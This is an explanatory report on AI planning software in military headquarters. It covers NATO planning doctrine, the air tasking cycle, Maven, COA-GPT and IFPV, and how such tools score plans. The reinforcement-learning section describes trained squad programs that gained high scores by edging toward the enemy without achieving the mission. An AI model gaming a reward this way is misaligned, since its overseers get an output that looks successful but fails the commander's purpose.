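# AI in military planning: the safety of machine-made plans, task allocation and tactics

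## How military plans are made and where AI enters

Military planning turns a mission into orders. A commander leads it, and a staff of officers gathers information, develops possible plans and writes the orders for the plan the commander picks. AI software can do parts of this work. Some programs propose plans. Others decide which unit should perform which task, or change what units do after a mission has begun. In the United States, AI software for commanders and staffs began with one army corps's experiment in 2020. By early 2026 it had reached every combatant command, the large headquarters that run American operations around the world. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco recount this history in *Beyond Targeting* (2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

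Public debate about military AI mostly concerns weapons, and whether a machine should ever select a target or fire. Planning software is used earlier, in the headquarters, and can cause harm without any weapon malfunctioning. For example, a helicopter crew following a plan with a wrong fuel figure is in danger even if the helicopter works properly.

### From a mission to orders

In an invented example, a commander must evacuate a town on the far bank of a river and has one crewed helicopter and one drone. The two aircraft must scout the crossing and hold a radio relay, which means one of them stays aloft where it can pass signals between the banks.

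NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026) divides planning into seven steps. Planning starts when a higher authority issues a directive and the staff establishes how much time it has. In mission analysis, the commander and staff work out what the mission requires, what limits apply and how it serves the higher commander's purpose. This analysis produces the commander's intent, a short statement of purpose and desired end state that guides subordinates when the plan no longer fits. For the river crossing, the intent might be that everyone is across before dark and that the people on the two banks never lose contact with each other. A drone operator cut off from headquarters could still use that statement to decide what to do.

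The staff then develops several courses of action, which are candidate plans stating which units do what, where, when and why. Before drafting them, NATO staffs consider what the adversary is most likely to do and what it could do that would be most dangerous. They then analyse the drafts and, if there is time, wargame them against those possibilities in rounds of action, reaction and counter-action. Under NATO's rule, the wargame results "do not validate or invalidate" a course of action and serve only to highlight risk and opportunity.

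The staff then compares the courses of action, applying the same criteria with the same weights to each. It records the results as numbers, ranks, words such as "good" and "bad", or free text, whichever the commander prefers. The commander may accept a course, modify it, merge it with another or have the staff develop a new one. In the last step, the staff writes up the choice as a concept of operations and then, in more detail, as an operation plan, while subordinate headquarters plan their own parts. After the order is issued, NATO expects the commander and staff to keep revising the plan as circumstances change, and to begin again if the mission or its main assumptions change.

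When headquarters plan one after another, NATO advises each, as a rule of thumb, to take no more than a third of the available time to reach its commander's decision, so that the levels below can plan and prepare. With nine hours' notice, the top headquarters can take up to three hours and the next one down up to two of the remaining six, which leaves at least four for the units that will carry out the plan.

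Staffs do not always plan as doctrine prescribes. The U.S. Army's *Military Decision-Making Process*, a handbook for staffs, exists to reverse bad planning habits the Army had observed in its training exercises. The Center for Army Lessons Learned warns that if a staff does not know the steps well, early mistakes cause more and more trouble as planning continues. A fair judgement of planning software must compare it with real staffs, tired and short of time, not with the diagram in the manual.

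### The tests of a course of action

A draft has to pass five tests before it can become the plan. The American and NATO versions of the tests differ slightly in wording, and the definitions here combine NATO's with those in the Marine Corps Association's *Marine Corps Planning Web*. The examples involve the river.

- Feasible: the force can do it with the time, space and resources it has. The helicopter carries enough fuel to scout the crossing and return.
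- Acceptable: the likely gain is worth the likely cost. NATO counts casualties, collateral effects, the impact on society and probable media reaction among the costs, along with forces and resources.
- Suitable: it accomplishes the mission and follows the commander's guidance. A plan that scouts the river thoroughly and leaves no daylight for moving people fails.
- Distinguishable, or "exclusive" in NATO's vocabulary: it differs enough from the other courses to give the commander a real choice. Two plans that differ only by ten minutes in the drone's take-off time are really one plan.
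- Complete: it covers who, what, when, where, why and, to a limited extent, how. NATO adds compliance with its doctrine to this test. A plan that assigns the scouting and forgets the relay is incomplete.

NATO staffs must adjust or reject a course of action that fails any one of these tests, which they call tests of viability. Others use "viable" more narrowly. In a 2025 trial of planning software at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, the word meant roughly that a plan could work within constraints such as fuel and force composition, according to a 2026 commentary in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine. That meaning is close to feasibility alone.

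Computers are also better suited to some of these tests than others. Feasibility is largely arithmetic, and a program with correct figures for fuel, range and time can check it faster than a person can. Completeness can partly be checked against a list. Acceptability requires a person's judgment. Somebody has to put a value on the helicopter crew's risk and on the evacuees' time before any calculation can settle whether the crew should fly into bad weather to save the evacuees an hour.

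A course of action that passes the five tests is then judged against the commander's own criteria. Examples in *COA War Game*, a Marine Corps University teaching module, include speed, risk, limits on casualties, logistics and political considerations. Commanders have wide latitude in choosing these criteria. Under the policy printed in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publications Planning Series*, American joint doctrine is official advice and the commander's judgement is paramount.

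### A real process: the 72-hour air tasking cycle

American forces use the joint air tasking cycle to plan each day's flying. The cycle takes 72 hours from the higher commander's guidance to the start of the flying day. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe its stages, some of which overlap.

| Stage | Hours before the flying day | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives and guidance | 72 to 60 | A directive for air operations |
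| Target development | 60 to 36 | A single list of targets in order of priority |
| Weaponeering and allocation | 48 to 18 | A master plan matching aircraft and weapons to missions |
| Order production | 18 to 12 | The air tasking order, special instructions and airspace rules |
| Execution | 0, for 24 hours | The flights themselves |
| Assessment | During and after | Reports that feed the next target list |

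Weaponeering means choosing a weapon for each target. Allocation means assigning aircraft, crews, escorts and refuelling tankers to the resulting missions and scheduling those missions. One cycle routinely covers hundreds of targets. Staffs have done most of the work on the target list in spreadsheets and slides, and copies at different headquarters stop matching. If a site moves from the target list to the no-strike list but a planner uses an old file, the resulting strike can kill civilians.

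The cycle is also rigid. The target list closes 36 hours before flying. After that, adding one mission means taking an aircraft from another, which then needs a replacement aircraft with a different tanker, and the changes spread through the plan. A few aircraft on alert can handle surprises, but not several dozen known targets that suddenly become urgent. One of the brief's two authors saw this frustrate General Tommy Franks during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

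Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco consider allocation ideally suited to software, because delivery firms such as FedEx and UPS already schedule their fleets by algorithm. They expect a draft schedule in minutes and a reviewed one in a few hours, compared with 12 to 18 hours now. They would leave weaponeering to experienced people, with software assembling the facts. These are forecasts, and they found no existing tool that manages the whole cycle. The comparison with delivery firms is also limited, because those firms do not have an opponent trying to destroy their vans. The two analysts think writing the software would be easier than getting the data it needs, much of which sits in slides and home-made spreadsheets at individual units.

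### What an AI decision-support system does

An AI decision-support system is software that uses AI to gather information, propose options or prepare orders for a person who decides. The literature has no agreed definition, but Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco offer one based on six functions. The system *ingests* varied data, from sensor reports to supply records, into one continuously updated store. It *generates* information tailored to a particular user, such as a list of the units likely to run out of ammunition first. It *enables* users to build their own displays and reports. It *automates* steps that follow a decision, such as formatting and sending an order. It *shares* the store with other authorised users, and it *interfaces* directly with older military systems, so users don't have to retype a location from one screen into another.

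Software described as "support" automates more than the word suggests. In Maven Smart System, the best-known American example, when a person approves a target, the software sends the target information and the order to fire to an artillery unit. The person still decides, but the message no longer passes through a clerk or junior officer who might notice a mistake in it.

The six functions describe a whole platform, which might perform all of them without producing a plan. To assess safety, it is more useful to ask what a given piece of software outputs and who receives it.

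Software that generates options gives a commander and staff candidate plans. For a river crossing, it might offer one plan to cross at the ferry landing around noon and another to cross at a ford upstream at first light. No forces move until the commander has chosen a plan, and the staff can reject both.

Task allocation software assigns tasks to crewed and uncrewed units and sets the order in which they are performed. For example, it may assign a helicopter to scout and a drone to hold the relay, or the reverse. Planners turn the assignment into orders, and the units carry them out. A commander who sees two options knows there was a choice to make, but the software usually produces a single schedule and doesn't show the rejected alternatives unless somebody asks for them.

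Software that chooses tactics works during the mission. It can be called a "tactics engine", though the term has no settled meaning. It chooses a move, which a pilot, an operator or the drone's autopilot then carries out. If the wind carries the drone behind a hill and the two banks lose contact, the program might move the drone or have the two aircraft swap roles. A person may have a few seconds to object, or no chance at all.

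Target recognition differs from all of these because it produces a label, such as "probably a truck", and doesn't assign tasks. The label usually comes with a confidence score. It can feed into a plan, and a false label can spoil that plan. An autonomous weapon, in the usual definition, selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has switched it on. Automatic engagement predates the present wave of AI. In the 1980s the American military fielded the air defence systems Patriot and Aegis, which could engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically when their operators turned that mode on.

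AI that proposes options or allocates tasks is clearly distinct from a weapon, because its output takes effect only when people or other systems carry it out. The distinction is less clear for AI that chooses tactics. A program that moves an unarmed relay drone is a navigation aid that makes some decisions, but the same program would be part of an autonomous weapon if it ran on an armed drone and had permission to pick targets and fire.

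Planning decisions also tend to depend on more conditions than decisions to strike. In *Modernizing Military Decision-Making* (2025), Quinn, Sickler and Wiltse, who serve on the staff of U.S. European Command, write that a strike has a handful of well-established conditions, such as legal approval, an acceptable level of collateral damage and a suitable weapon within reach. Committing a reserve force or launching an amphibious landing, they write, can depend on hundreds of conditions that affect one another. Good results on strike decisions are therefore not enough to show that a tool will work for planning campaigns.

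### In use and on trial by late 2026

Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, has more public evidence behind it than any other fielded system. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tried it in August 2020 with little success, but by 2022 had made it central to its targeting work. In 2025 the director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency announced that it had 20,000 active users. News reports and Central Command partly attribute the fast pace of targeting in Operation Epic Fury in 2026 to AI tools.

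The most quoted figure for Maven comes from a 2024 study by CSET and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which reported that 20 people did targeting work that had taken 2,000 in Iraq in 2003. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco use it as their benchmark for what other processes might gain. The study came from outside the corps, which gives it more weight than a press release, but it compares one corps in 2022 with an invasion nineteen years earlier, and much besides the software had changed. A headcount also doesn't measure how many of the targets were right. The figure covers only targeting, and the public evidence on wider planning is thinner. Quinn and colleagues describe how European Command uses Maven to track the conditions for a commander's larger decisions and to reassess options as events unfold. They are well placed to know, but they are also advocating for a project of their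 own headquarters, and they argue more from the complexity of the problem than from measured results.

The Pentagon launched Agent Network in June 2026. According to War on the Rocks, it continuously scans intelligence and operational systems and turns what it finds into options for commanders within seconds, while people still select the targets. If this description is accurate, Agent Network is a generator of options in the sense given above. The description is an official claim reported second-hand, and no independent test has confirmed it.

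The Army Research Laboratory took COA-GPT, an experimental generative planning tool, to Project Convergence Capstone 6, a large Army exercise at Fort Irwin, California, from 17 to 29 July 2026. In an Army release that DVIDS, the American military's media service, carried on the last day of the exercise, the laboratory called COA-GPT a testbed that could cut planning from days or hours to seconds. The release contains no measurements. The researchers see an unsolved problem in how soldiers spread across several headquarters can make their intent clear to a machine, and they are testing drawings on a shared map as one answer. The trial at Nellis and other Air Force experiments do have published scores, but on small, carefully prepared problems.

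Evidence from outside the United States is less complete. NATO was adopting Maven by April 2025, according to Quinn and colleagues. Ukraine has adopted Delta, which combines intelligence from many sources to support military decisions, most often about targets. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite reports of Chinese experiments with both strategic and tactical systems. Chinese procurement documents, as cited in War on the Rocks, present such software partly as a way to address perceived weaknesses in the officer corps. Procurement documents are good evidence that an army wants a system, but poor evidence that it has one.

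### Why armed forces want it

The reason officers give most readily for using AI in planning is the volume of data. Quinn and colleagues cite Eisenhower's decision to invade Normandy in 1944, when the weather alone required planners to consider tides, sea states, wind, cloud, visibility and moonlight together. Drones and sensors have since multiplied the information available to a headquarters, but combatant commands still rely heavily on paper reports, slides, emails and telephone calls. A single digital store would help even without AI-generated plans, because staff would no longer work from outdated target lists or retype locations.

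Leaders publicly justify using AI in planning by its speed. In a March 2026 post quoted by Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, Admiral Brad Cooper claimed that advanced AI could finish in seconds work that once took people hours or days, and he insisted that humans would always make the final decision to shoot. Whether speed makes a plan safer depends on how the saved time is used. A headquarters that finishes early can give the time to its subordinates, as NATO's one-third rule intends, or examine more alternatives. It can also act sooner. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco see both uses for the time saved, and one risk they list is that leaders will underestimate how long the remaining human judgements take.

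The third motive is survival. A large headquarters has many vehicles and radios, and an enemy can find it by its emissions and hit it from a distance. Army planners who have studied the war in Ukraine want command posts that are smaller, more scattered and quicker to move. If software collected the data and assembled the briefings, fewer officers would have to be there. The same War on the Rocks commentary that makes this case also warns that a smaller staff has fewer spare people to keep it working when the network is cut or a section chief is lost, and that a staff that has stopped practising without the software may be unable to plan when it fails. The commentary proposes cutting the jobs that produce information and keeping the experienced officers who can challenge it, starting with a pilot at one headquarters.

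## How software generates and ranks courses of action

Officers can challenge a machine-made plan more effectively if they know how the software arrived at it. Planning software generates candidate plans and ranks them using an objective function, a formula that turns a plan's expected results into a single score. For the river evacuation, the formula might add points for each person who crosses before dark and subtract points for every minute without a radio link.

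Published systems mostly generate plans in one of four ways: search over a combat simulation, reinforcement learning, a language model with military doctrine in its prompt, or a language model joined to other programs that plot routes, check rules and play the enemy. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026), a South Korean design proposal, notes that secrecy makes it hard to judge how mature military versions are. Developers' published measurements come from games, simulations and written tests, not from operations.

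### Search over a combat simulation

The U.S. Army's Artificial Intelligence Course of Action Recommender started from a plan written by a person. Army Times reported in March 2021 that the Army's C5ISR Center, a research centre for command and communications technology, was developing it with the research organisation MITRE. A commander entered the plan with objectives and priorities, and the software tried alternatives in a simulation of ground combat. It then drew a graph comparing their results with those of the original plan. The commander could watch any of the simulated battles, pausing it or speeding it up, before deciding whether to trust the result.

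Members of the same team had already described a prototype in *AI-enabled wargaming in the military decision making process* (Schwartz, O'Neill and colleagues, 2020). Staff supplied a friendly plan and an enemy plan. The program changed the friendly plan, ran a combat simulation to score the new version, and repeated the process. The paper lists genetic algorithms among its keywords. A genetic algorithm keeps a pool of candidates, alters and recombines them, and carries the best scorers into the next round. For the river evacuation, such a program might launch the drone ten minutes earlier or swap the two aircraft's tasks, and keep whichever version got more people across.

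Each new version of a plan needs another simulation run, so the team saved time by allowing only changes that made sense under military doctrine. This rules out many nonsensical plans, but also any good plan that doctrine does not cover.

This method's typical fault is producing plans that suit the simulation better than the battlefield, because the search can only account for what the simulation represents. Dan O'Neill, an engineer at the C5ISR Center, told Army Times that accurate models of cyberattacks and electronic warfare were "really, really difficult" to build. His team had considered stand-ins, such as cutting a unit's combat power or the range of its equipment. Using a single enemy plan causes a similar problem, because the best response to one plan may be a poor response to another. Army Times reported that the tool had found improvements in commanders' plans but gave no figures.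 In the 2020 prototype, an improvement meant a better result in the same simulation that had guided the search.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. It begins with roughly random moves in a simulated world, receives a reward or penalty after each one, and gradually shifts towards moves that lead to a higher total reward. Developers supply the simulated situation, the permitted moves and the reward formula. The output is a policy, a rule that picks a move for any situation. Running the policy from the starting position produces a plan.

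Training usually aims to maximise the expected value of this sum:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the current step, r₁ the reward for the next step, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.99, a reward of 10 points a hundred steps away counts as about 3.7 points now.

The Army Research Laboratory tested this method in TigerClaw, a scenario it built inside the commercial strategy game StarCraft II. A friendly force has to cross a riverbed and destroy the enemy on the other side. Waytowich, Hare and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Guide Multiple Heterogeneous Actors from a Single Human Demonstration*, trained several programs to command the friendly force. The most successful one used a human player's battle as a curriculum. Training began near the end of that battle, when the program had only a few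 good moves left to make. Each time the program had matched the human's score in at least 50 battles, the starting point moved back by a fifth of the battle, until the program was playing from the beginning.

Given images of the map, this program lost an average of 2.94 units, close to the human's 2.80, but it destroyed 13.17 enemy units while the human destroyed all 17. A program trained on the same images without the curriculum lost 13.57 units. Each program trained for around 112,000 simulated battles and would generally need retraining for a new map or a different mix of forces.

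In *AGAMOTTO*, Corbett (2026) tried to solve the problem of training for each mission, working at West Point. He simulated a squad of about ten soldiers with orders to destroy an enemy squad of similar size in a digital copy of a training village at Fort Irwin. He allowed six hours, roughly the time a small unit has to plan, and used one desktop computer costing $4,000 to $5,000. All five versions of the program finished within four hours. Four never killed an enemy, and one of those four had the highest score, 8.66.

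Corbett's reward table suggests how that could happen. The squad earned 5 points for destroying the enemy squad, 0.45 for each enemy soldier killed and 0.002 for each decision that brought it closer to the enemy. One of the versions that made no kills scored 8.20. According to the table, it could have earned points only by getting closer, which implies at least 4,100 such decisions in an episode that allowed 5,000 steps.

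The discount factor worsened the problem. At Corbett's setting of 0.99, the 5 points for a victory a thousand decisions away count as only about 0.0002 points, a tenth of what the program gets immediately for one step forward. This calculation uses his published settings, but his own explanation is different. He thinks the programs settled too early on routes that were better than nearby alternatives but not the best available. Both explanations could be true.

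The version that did kill an enemy averaged one kill and half a friendly loss per episode. Its score of 2.04 is not comparable with the others because Corbett had removed the points for individual casualties from its scoring formula. He now proposes to train on the squad leader's plan as an example to improve on, but he has not yet tested this.

The typical fault of reinforcement learning is therefore a policy that collects the reward without achieving the purpose behind it. This fault does not show in a high score or a levelled-off learning curve, so somebody has to look at what the squad did.

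### A language model with doctrine in its prompt

COA-GPT, the tool that the Army Research Laboratory took to Fort Irwin in July 2026, began as an experiment with a general-purpose language model. Goecks and Waytowich (2024), in *COA-GPT*, used versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 without training them further. Their prompt gave the model its role as a commander's assistant, the commands it could use, and short notes naming types of manoeuvre and of offensive and defensive tasks. It also gave the mission and the locations of four bridges, and listed every unit on both sides with its exact position. Real staffs rarely know the enemy's positions that well. One version of the tool also received a picture of the map.

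The model returned a named plan with a short summary and one command for every friendly unit. The prompt also required an explanation of why the plan was feasible, acceptable, suitable and distinguishable, which are four of the five tests a staff applies to a draft plan. This explanation can help a reviewer, but it comes from the same model and doesn't check the plan.

Goecks and Waytowich ran the plans in TigerClaw. The friendly side had 16 units: nine armour, three mechanised infantry, two aviation, one mortar and one reconnaissance. The 17 opposing units were mostly mechanised infantry, with two artillery units and one each of aviation, anti-armour and infantry. The game's built-in script controlled them and never changed its approach in response to a plan. The opponents took up fixed positions at the three main crossings and fired at anything that came within range, while their aviation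 unit flew a fixed patrol.

Some plans then went through one or two rounds of human feedback, worded the same for every plan, which kept the comparison fair. In the first round, the instruction was to send both friendly aviation units against the enemy's aviation. In the second, it was to have only the scout hold one of the bridges and to split the ground force into two groups that would advance on the enemy artillery. A person worked out these tactics for this particular scenario, so any improvement reflects that person's planning as well as the model's ability to follow instructions.

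The researchers generated five plans with each of six variants of the tool and ran each plan ten times. They compared the results with those of the four programs that Waytowich and colleagues had trained and those of a human expert who played the scenario 15 times. The text-only variant beat all four trained programs on average total reward even without feedback. The variant that used a picture merely matched them until it received feedback. Feedback raised the average reward and reduced the variation between runs. The best of the six variants scored 3.4% below the human expert.

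The results for friendly casualties were much less encouraging. Goecks and Waytowich state that COA-GPT's plans lost more friendly units than the baselines did, even after feedback, but they show its casualty figures only in charts. The casualty figures below for the other players come from the 2022 study.

| Who commanded | Friendly units lost, of 16 | Enemy units destroyed, of 17 | Average total reward |
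|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 2.80 | 17.00 | Highest |
| Trained with curriculum, map images | 2.94 | 13.17 | Below COA-GPT |
| Trained with curriculum, numerical data | 10.66 | 13.08 | Below COA-GPT |
| Trained without curriculum, map images | 13.57 | 15.02 | Below COA-GPT |
| Trained without curriculum, numerical data | 11.22 | 12.33 | Below COA-GPT |
| COA-GPT | More than the baselines | Similar to the baselines | Best variant 3.4% below the human |

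If "more than the baselines" means more than every one of them, forces following COA-GPT's plans lost over 13 of their 16 units on average. Goecks and Waytowich suggest this was because COA-GPT gave each unit a single command at the start and never revised it, whereas the trained programs and the human gave commands throughout the battle. The comparison therefore reflects both the quality of the plan and the ability to react. COA-GPT might have lost fewer units if it had been able to issue new orders, although a plan that works only with constant correction is not a very good one.

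*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested twenty models newer than GPT-4 on mission analysis, the step before a staff drafts courses of action. Planning experts wrote ten fictional crises, each with ten to twelve documents, and 1,257 requirements for judging the models' written analyses. The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, met 62% of the requirements. Across the main group of sixteen models, the pass rate was 58% on points stated in a single document and 33% on judgements that a reader had to infer.

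Six in ten failures were omissions and fewer than 2% were incorrect or unsupported statements, though the researchers' sorting method left 28% unclassified. Each analysis also contained three to five mistakes of types the experts had listed in advance, such as treating an uncertain report as fact. The benchmark includes no analyses written by people, so readers can't tell from it whether a human staff would do better. The experts who checked the grading agreed with each other only moderately.

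A language model's typical fault is therefore to write a fluent plan that leaves something out. For the river crossing, it might describe the flights in detail but omit who provides the radio relay while the drone's battery is changed. A reviewer will find an omission harder to notice than a false statement, because there is no wrong sentence to catch.

The main advantage of language models is speed. COA-GPT produced a plan in seconds and a final version, including time for feedback, in minutes. In an exercise described in Small Wars Journal, two groups of officer-students using AI completed nine wargame turns in under three hours, while groups without it completed two at most. These turn counts do not measure whether the plans improved.

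### A language model joined to other programs

Language models are poor at geometry and arithmetic, which other software does well. *IFPV* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Zhengzhou University in China, therefore divides planning among several programs. The system takes as input the commander's intent in ordinary language and the positions, condition and ammunition of the forces on both sides. In the test scenario, bombers and fighters attack a defended command post in a two-dimensional simulator.

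1. A "Pathfinder" proposes routes that reach the target and avoid known threats.
2. An "Analyst" runs a quick forecast for each route and estimates the chance of success, the losses and the time needed.
3. A "Planner" turns the routes and estimates into a timetable of actions for every aircraft.
4. A "Validator" applies fixed rules on resources, timing and the logic of the actions. If the plan breaks a rule, the Validator sends the error back to the Planner for repair.

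The system then tests the finished plan against a simulated opponent. Huang and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to play this opponent, using records of battles from the same simulator. The model predicts where the attacking aircraft will go next and uses those predictions to direct the defences. Its training gave extra weight to predicting the bombers correctly. The attacking side follows its timetable without adjustment, so that the result reflects the plan rather than later improvisation. The system repeats the battle many times and combines the success rate, the losses, the ammunition used and the aircraft's deviation from their planned routes into one score.

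The reported 19.4% gain in mission success compares the full planning system with one language model writing the whole plan in a single step. Success rose from 72% to 86%, which is 14 percentage points, or 19.4% of the starting figure. Average losses fell from 2.28 platforms to 1.33. Both plans faced a simpler opponent, labelled "No_Brain", rather than the trained one. Against the trained opponent, the full system still did better, succeeding in 61% of runs, compared with 49% for plans by Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best general-purpose model tested.

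Adding programs did not always help. When Huang and colleagues removed only the Pathfinder, the success rate dropped to 65%, below the single language model's 72%.

Huang and colleagues report that their trained opponent raised the suppression rate, the share of runs in which a plan fails, by 31.8% compared with a traditional rule-based validator. This figure measures the severity of the test, not the quality of the plans. Their detailed results do not yield that number. If No_Brain is the rule-based validator, the average suppression rate across the eight comparisons they list rises from 66.2% to 71.5%, a relative increase of about 8%. The trained opponent seems to be the tougher test, but it is unclear by how much.

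A third opponent, the general-purpose language model GLM-5, directed the defences surprisingly badly. Plans succeeded more often against it than against No_Brain in five of six comparisons, and equally often in the sixth. All of Gemini's plans for the easier scenario succeeded against GLM-5, compared with 59% against No_Brain. A headquarters that uses a language model to play the enemy may therefore get an easier test than it expects.

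The typical fault of a combined system is that its parts can share the same error. In IFPV, the opponent learned from the simulator that also scored the plans. If the simulator gives a missile too short a range, the opponent learns from battles with the wrong range and the scoring repeats the mistake. The plan then appears to have passed several checks, although they all depended on one wrong number. The rule-based Validator improves on a language model alone because it can catch an impossible timetable every time, but it applies only the rules that somebody wrote.

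### What a score rewards

An objective function is a proxy: a number that stands in for what the commander wants. TigerClaw's formula is simple enough to examine in full. Both the trained programs and COA-GPT earned 10 points for each friendly unit that crossed a bridge and 10 for each enemy unit destroyed. They lost 10 points for each friendly unit lost and 10 for each one that retreated over a bridge. Written out, the score is

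10 × (crossings + enemy units destroyed − friendly units lost − retreats).

One crossing therefore offsets the loss of one unit. Under this formula, COA-GPT could outscore the trained programs while losing more units. It destroyed about as many enemy units as they did, so its extra points must have come from more crossings or fewer retreats.

Suppose each unit can earn points for crossing only once. In one plan, all 16 friendly units cross and destroy all 17 enemy units, but all 16 are lost, for a score of 160 + 170 − 160 = 170. In another, eight units cross, destroy nine enemy units and suffer no losses, for a score of 80 + 90 = 170. The formula rates these plans as equal, although the first leaves the commander with no force. The published formula also gives no points for seizing the objective on the far bank, which was the mission in COA-GPT's prompt.

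A commander might accept heavy losses to cross a river, and losing a few units may be justified if they hold a bridge long enough for thousands of people to escape. But a commander would probably not assign every unit the same fixed value in every situation. This formula counts a scout as much as a tank unit, and the sixteenth crossing as much as the first. The plan it ranks higher depends on the penalty a developer chose for each loss. With a penalty of 30 points, the plan that destroys everything and loses everyone would score −150, while the cautious plan would still score 170.

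Other developers have chosen different weights. In Corbett's formula, a friendly soldier's death subtracts 0.50 points and an enemy soldier's death adds 0.45. *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues, 2026) scores a plan as 0.5 × effectiveness − 0.3 × cost − 0.2 × risk. None of these weights is obviously right. The Course of Action Recommender at least let users enter their own priorities.

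There is still a good argument for scoring plans. A staff that judges plans by discussion also trades lives against time and ground, usually without stating the rate. A formula puts the rate in writing, where a commander can object to it. It also treats every plan the same way, as NATO asks staffs to do when they compare courses of action. This benefit depends on the commander seeing the weights. Displaying casualties separately next to the total would also help, because a total can hide them.

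### Why the top-scored plan tends to disappoint

Even a formula with perfect weights relies on predictions that contain errors. Choosing the plan with the highest predicted score therefore tends to select one whose score was overestimated. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006.

Four evacuation plans might be equally good, each with a true value of 50. A simulation scores each plan independently, either 10 points too high or 10 points too low, with equal probability. Each score is right on average, but the highest of the four will be 60 unless all four errors are negative, which happens one time in 16. The average top score is therefore 58.75, so a commander who relies on the top score will overestimate the plan's value by 8.75 points on average.

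The curse can also lead to the wrong choice. Suppose one of the four plans uses a familiar route, and the simulation correctly scores it at 55. The other three are novel plans worth 50, with the same errors as before. In seven cases out of eight, at least one of the novel plans scores 60 and ranks first. The software then passes over the best plan because it overestimated a worse one. Methods that try thousands of candidates are especially prone to this, since every extra candidate is another chance for a large error.

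COA-GPT's reported rewards mostly avoid this problem because they are averages over all the plans each variant generated. A headquarters that generated five plans and chose the top scorer would not have that protection. The 3.4% gap may also make COA-GPT look slightly better than it is, because it comes from the best of six variants.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust uncertain scores towards the average before comparing them. The adjusted score is

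m + w × (s − m), where w = V ÷ (V + E).

Here s is the plan's score, m is the average value of plans of this kind, V is the variance of their true values and E is the variance of the scoring error. Variance, the square of the standard deviation, measures spread. Suppose that m is 50 and that true values typically differ from it by 5, so V is 25. The novel plans have scoring errors of 10 points, so E is 100, w is 0.2 and their score of 60 shrinks to 52. The familiar plan has no scoring error, so its w is 1, its score stays at 55 and it now ranks first, as it should.

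E is hard to know because a headquarters seldom has many real operations to compare with its forecasts, whereas a delivery company can compare thousands of predicted journeys with what happened. The adjustment also does not correct an error that affects every plan equally, such as one caused by a simulation that omits bad weather.

Another approach is to score each plan against several enemy responses and use the worst result. Vidra and colleagues tried a simple version in 50 invented scenarios, using programs that drew plans at random, without a language model. Each friendly plan stayed fixed while the enemy chose the best of several plans. On a scale where 0.5 means the sides are even, the friendly side's average score was 0.516 against one enemy plan, 0.485 against the best of eight and 0.479 against the best of sixteen. In a simplified wargame, the friendly side's win rate fell from 92%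 to 82% when the enemy could choose from eight plans.

These results support testing a plan against more than one response, but less strongly than they appear to. The advantage score is based on the difference between the two plans' quality scores, each calculated without considering the opposing plan. The enemy therefore chose its highest-scoring plan rather than the best response to the friendly plan. The wargame result is not independent evidence, because its formula uses the same quality scores.

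Vidra and colleagues also had five programs propose plans for friendly forces, let simulated enemies criticise the plans, and revised the two best. The average advantage rose to 0.509, but the win rate was still 82%. The revisions had no clear effect on how much the enemy's responses hurt the plan.

A second evaluator can help more if its errors are unrelated to those of the original simulation. In the example with four equal plans, such an evaluator would score the winner at 50 on average, which removes the exaggeration. Averaging both evaluators' scores before choosing helps less, because the average top score falls only from 58.75 to about 56.8. An evaluator that makes the same errors as the original simulation would score the winner at 60 again. Similarly, running the same simulation a hundred times averages out the random variation between runs but does not correct mistakes in the model.

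Experienced officers are one source of independent judgement. Huang and colleagues had human experts and a language model rank seven plans on paper, and compared both rankings with the simulation's. The experts' ranking differed from the simulation's only in the order of the top two plans. The language model put four of the seven plans in a different position, and it gave fourth place to a plan that suffered severe losses in the simulation. Seven plans are a very small sample. Huang and colleagues also treated the simulation's ranking as correct, so their comparison cannot show whether the experts or the simulator were right about the top plan.

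## What "viable" means and what the experiments measured

In January 2026 the U.S. Air Force announced that the best of several AI tools produced plans with "97% viability and tactical validity", while human planners scored 48%. An article in War on the Rocks cites the result to argue for smaller headquarters. But viability is only part of what makes a plan good, and the Air Force has published little about how it scored the plans.

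### Four properties of a plan

Staffs already test whether a plan is feasible and acceptable, and their test of suitability mostly covers whether it is faithful to the commander's intent. When judging acceptability, they also count the adversary's likely response against the plan. None of doctrine's five tests deals directly with robustness, which is whether a plan still works when conditions change unexpectedly. Staffs examine that mainly by wargaming.

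Suppose the helicopter in the river evacuation needs 70 minutes to scout the crossing and return, and carries fuel for 80. The plan is feasible in the calm air the planner expects. A headwind that added 15 minutes would leave the helicopter five minutes short of fuel, so the plan is not very robust.

Robustness can be written as a probability:

R(p) = Σ P(c) × W(p, c)

Here c is one set of conditions, P(c) is the chance that those conditions occur, and W(p, c) is 1 if plan p works under them and 0 otherwise. The sum runs over every set of conditions considered. A feasibility check calculates W only once, for the expected conditions.

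Suppose there is a 60% chance of calm air, a 30% chance of a headwind and a 10% chance of a storm that grounds the helicopter. The 70-minute plan works only in calm air, so its robustness is 0.6. A flight that takes 60 minutes in calm air would take 75 minutes in the headwind, which is still within the fuel limit, so its robustness is 0.9. Both plans pass the same feasibility check. Such probabilities are much harder to estimate in war, because an opponent chooses some of the conditions.

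### The first DASH experiment

The 97% figure comes from the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH, a series of two-week experiments that began in April 2025. Developers write software during each experiment, and battle managers, who direct aircraft and match them to tasks, try it in a simulated conflict. The 805th Combat Training Squadron, also called the Shadow Operations Center-Nellis, hosts the experiments at an unclassified office in downtown Las Vegas, where companies and allies can take part.

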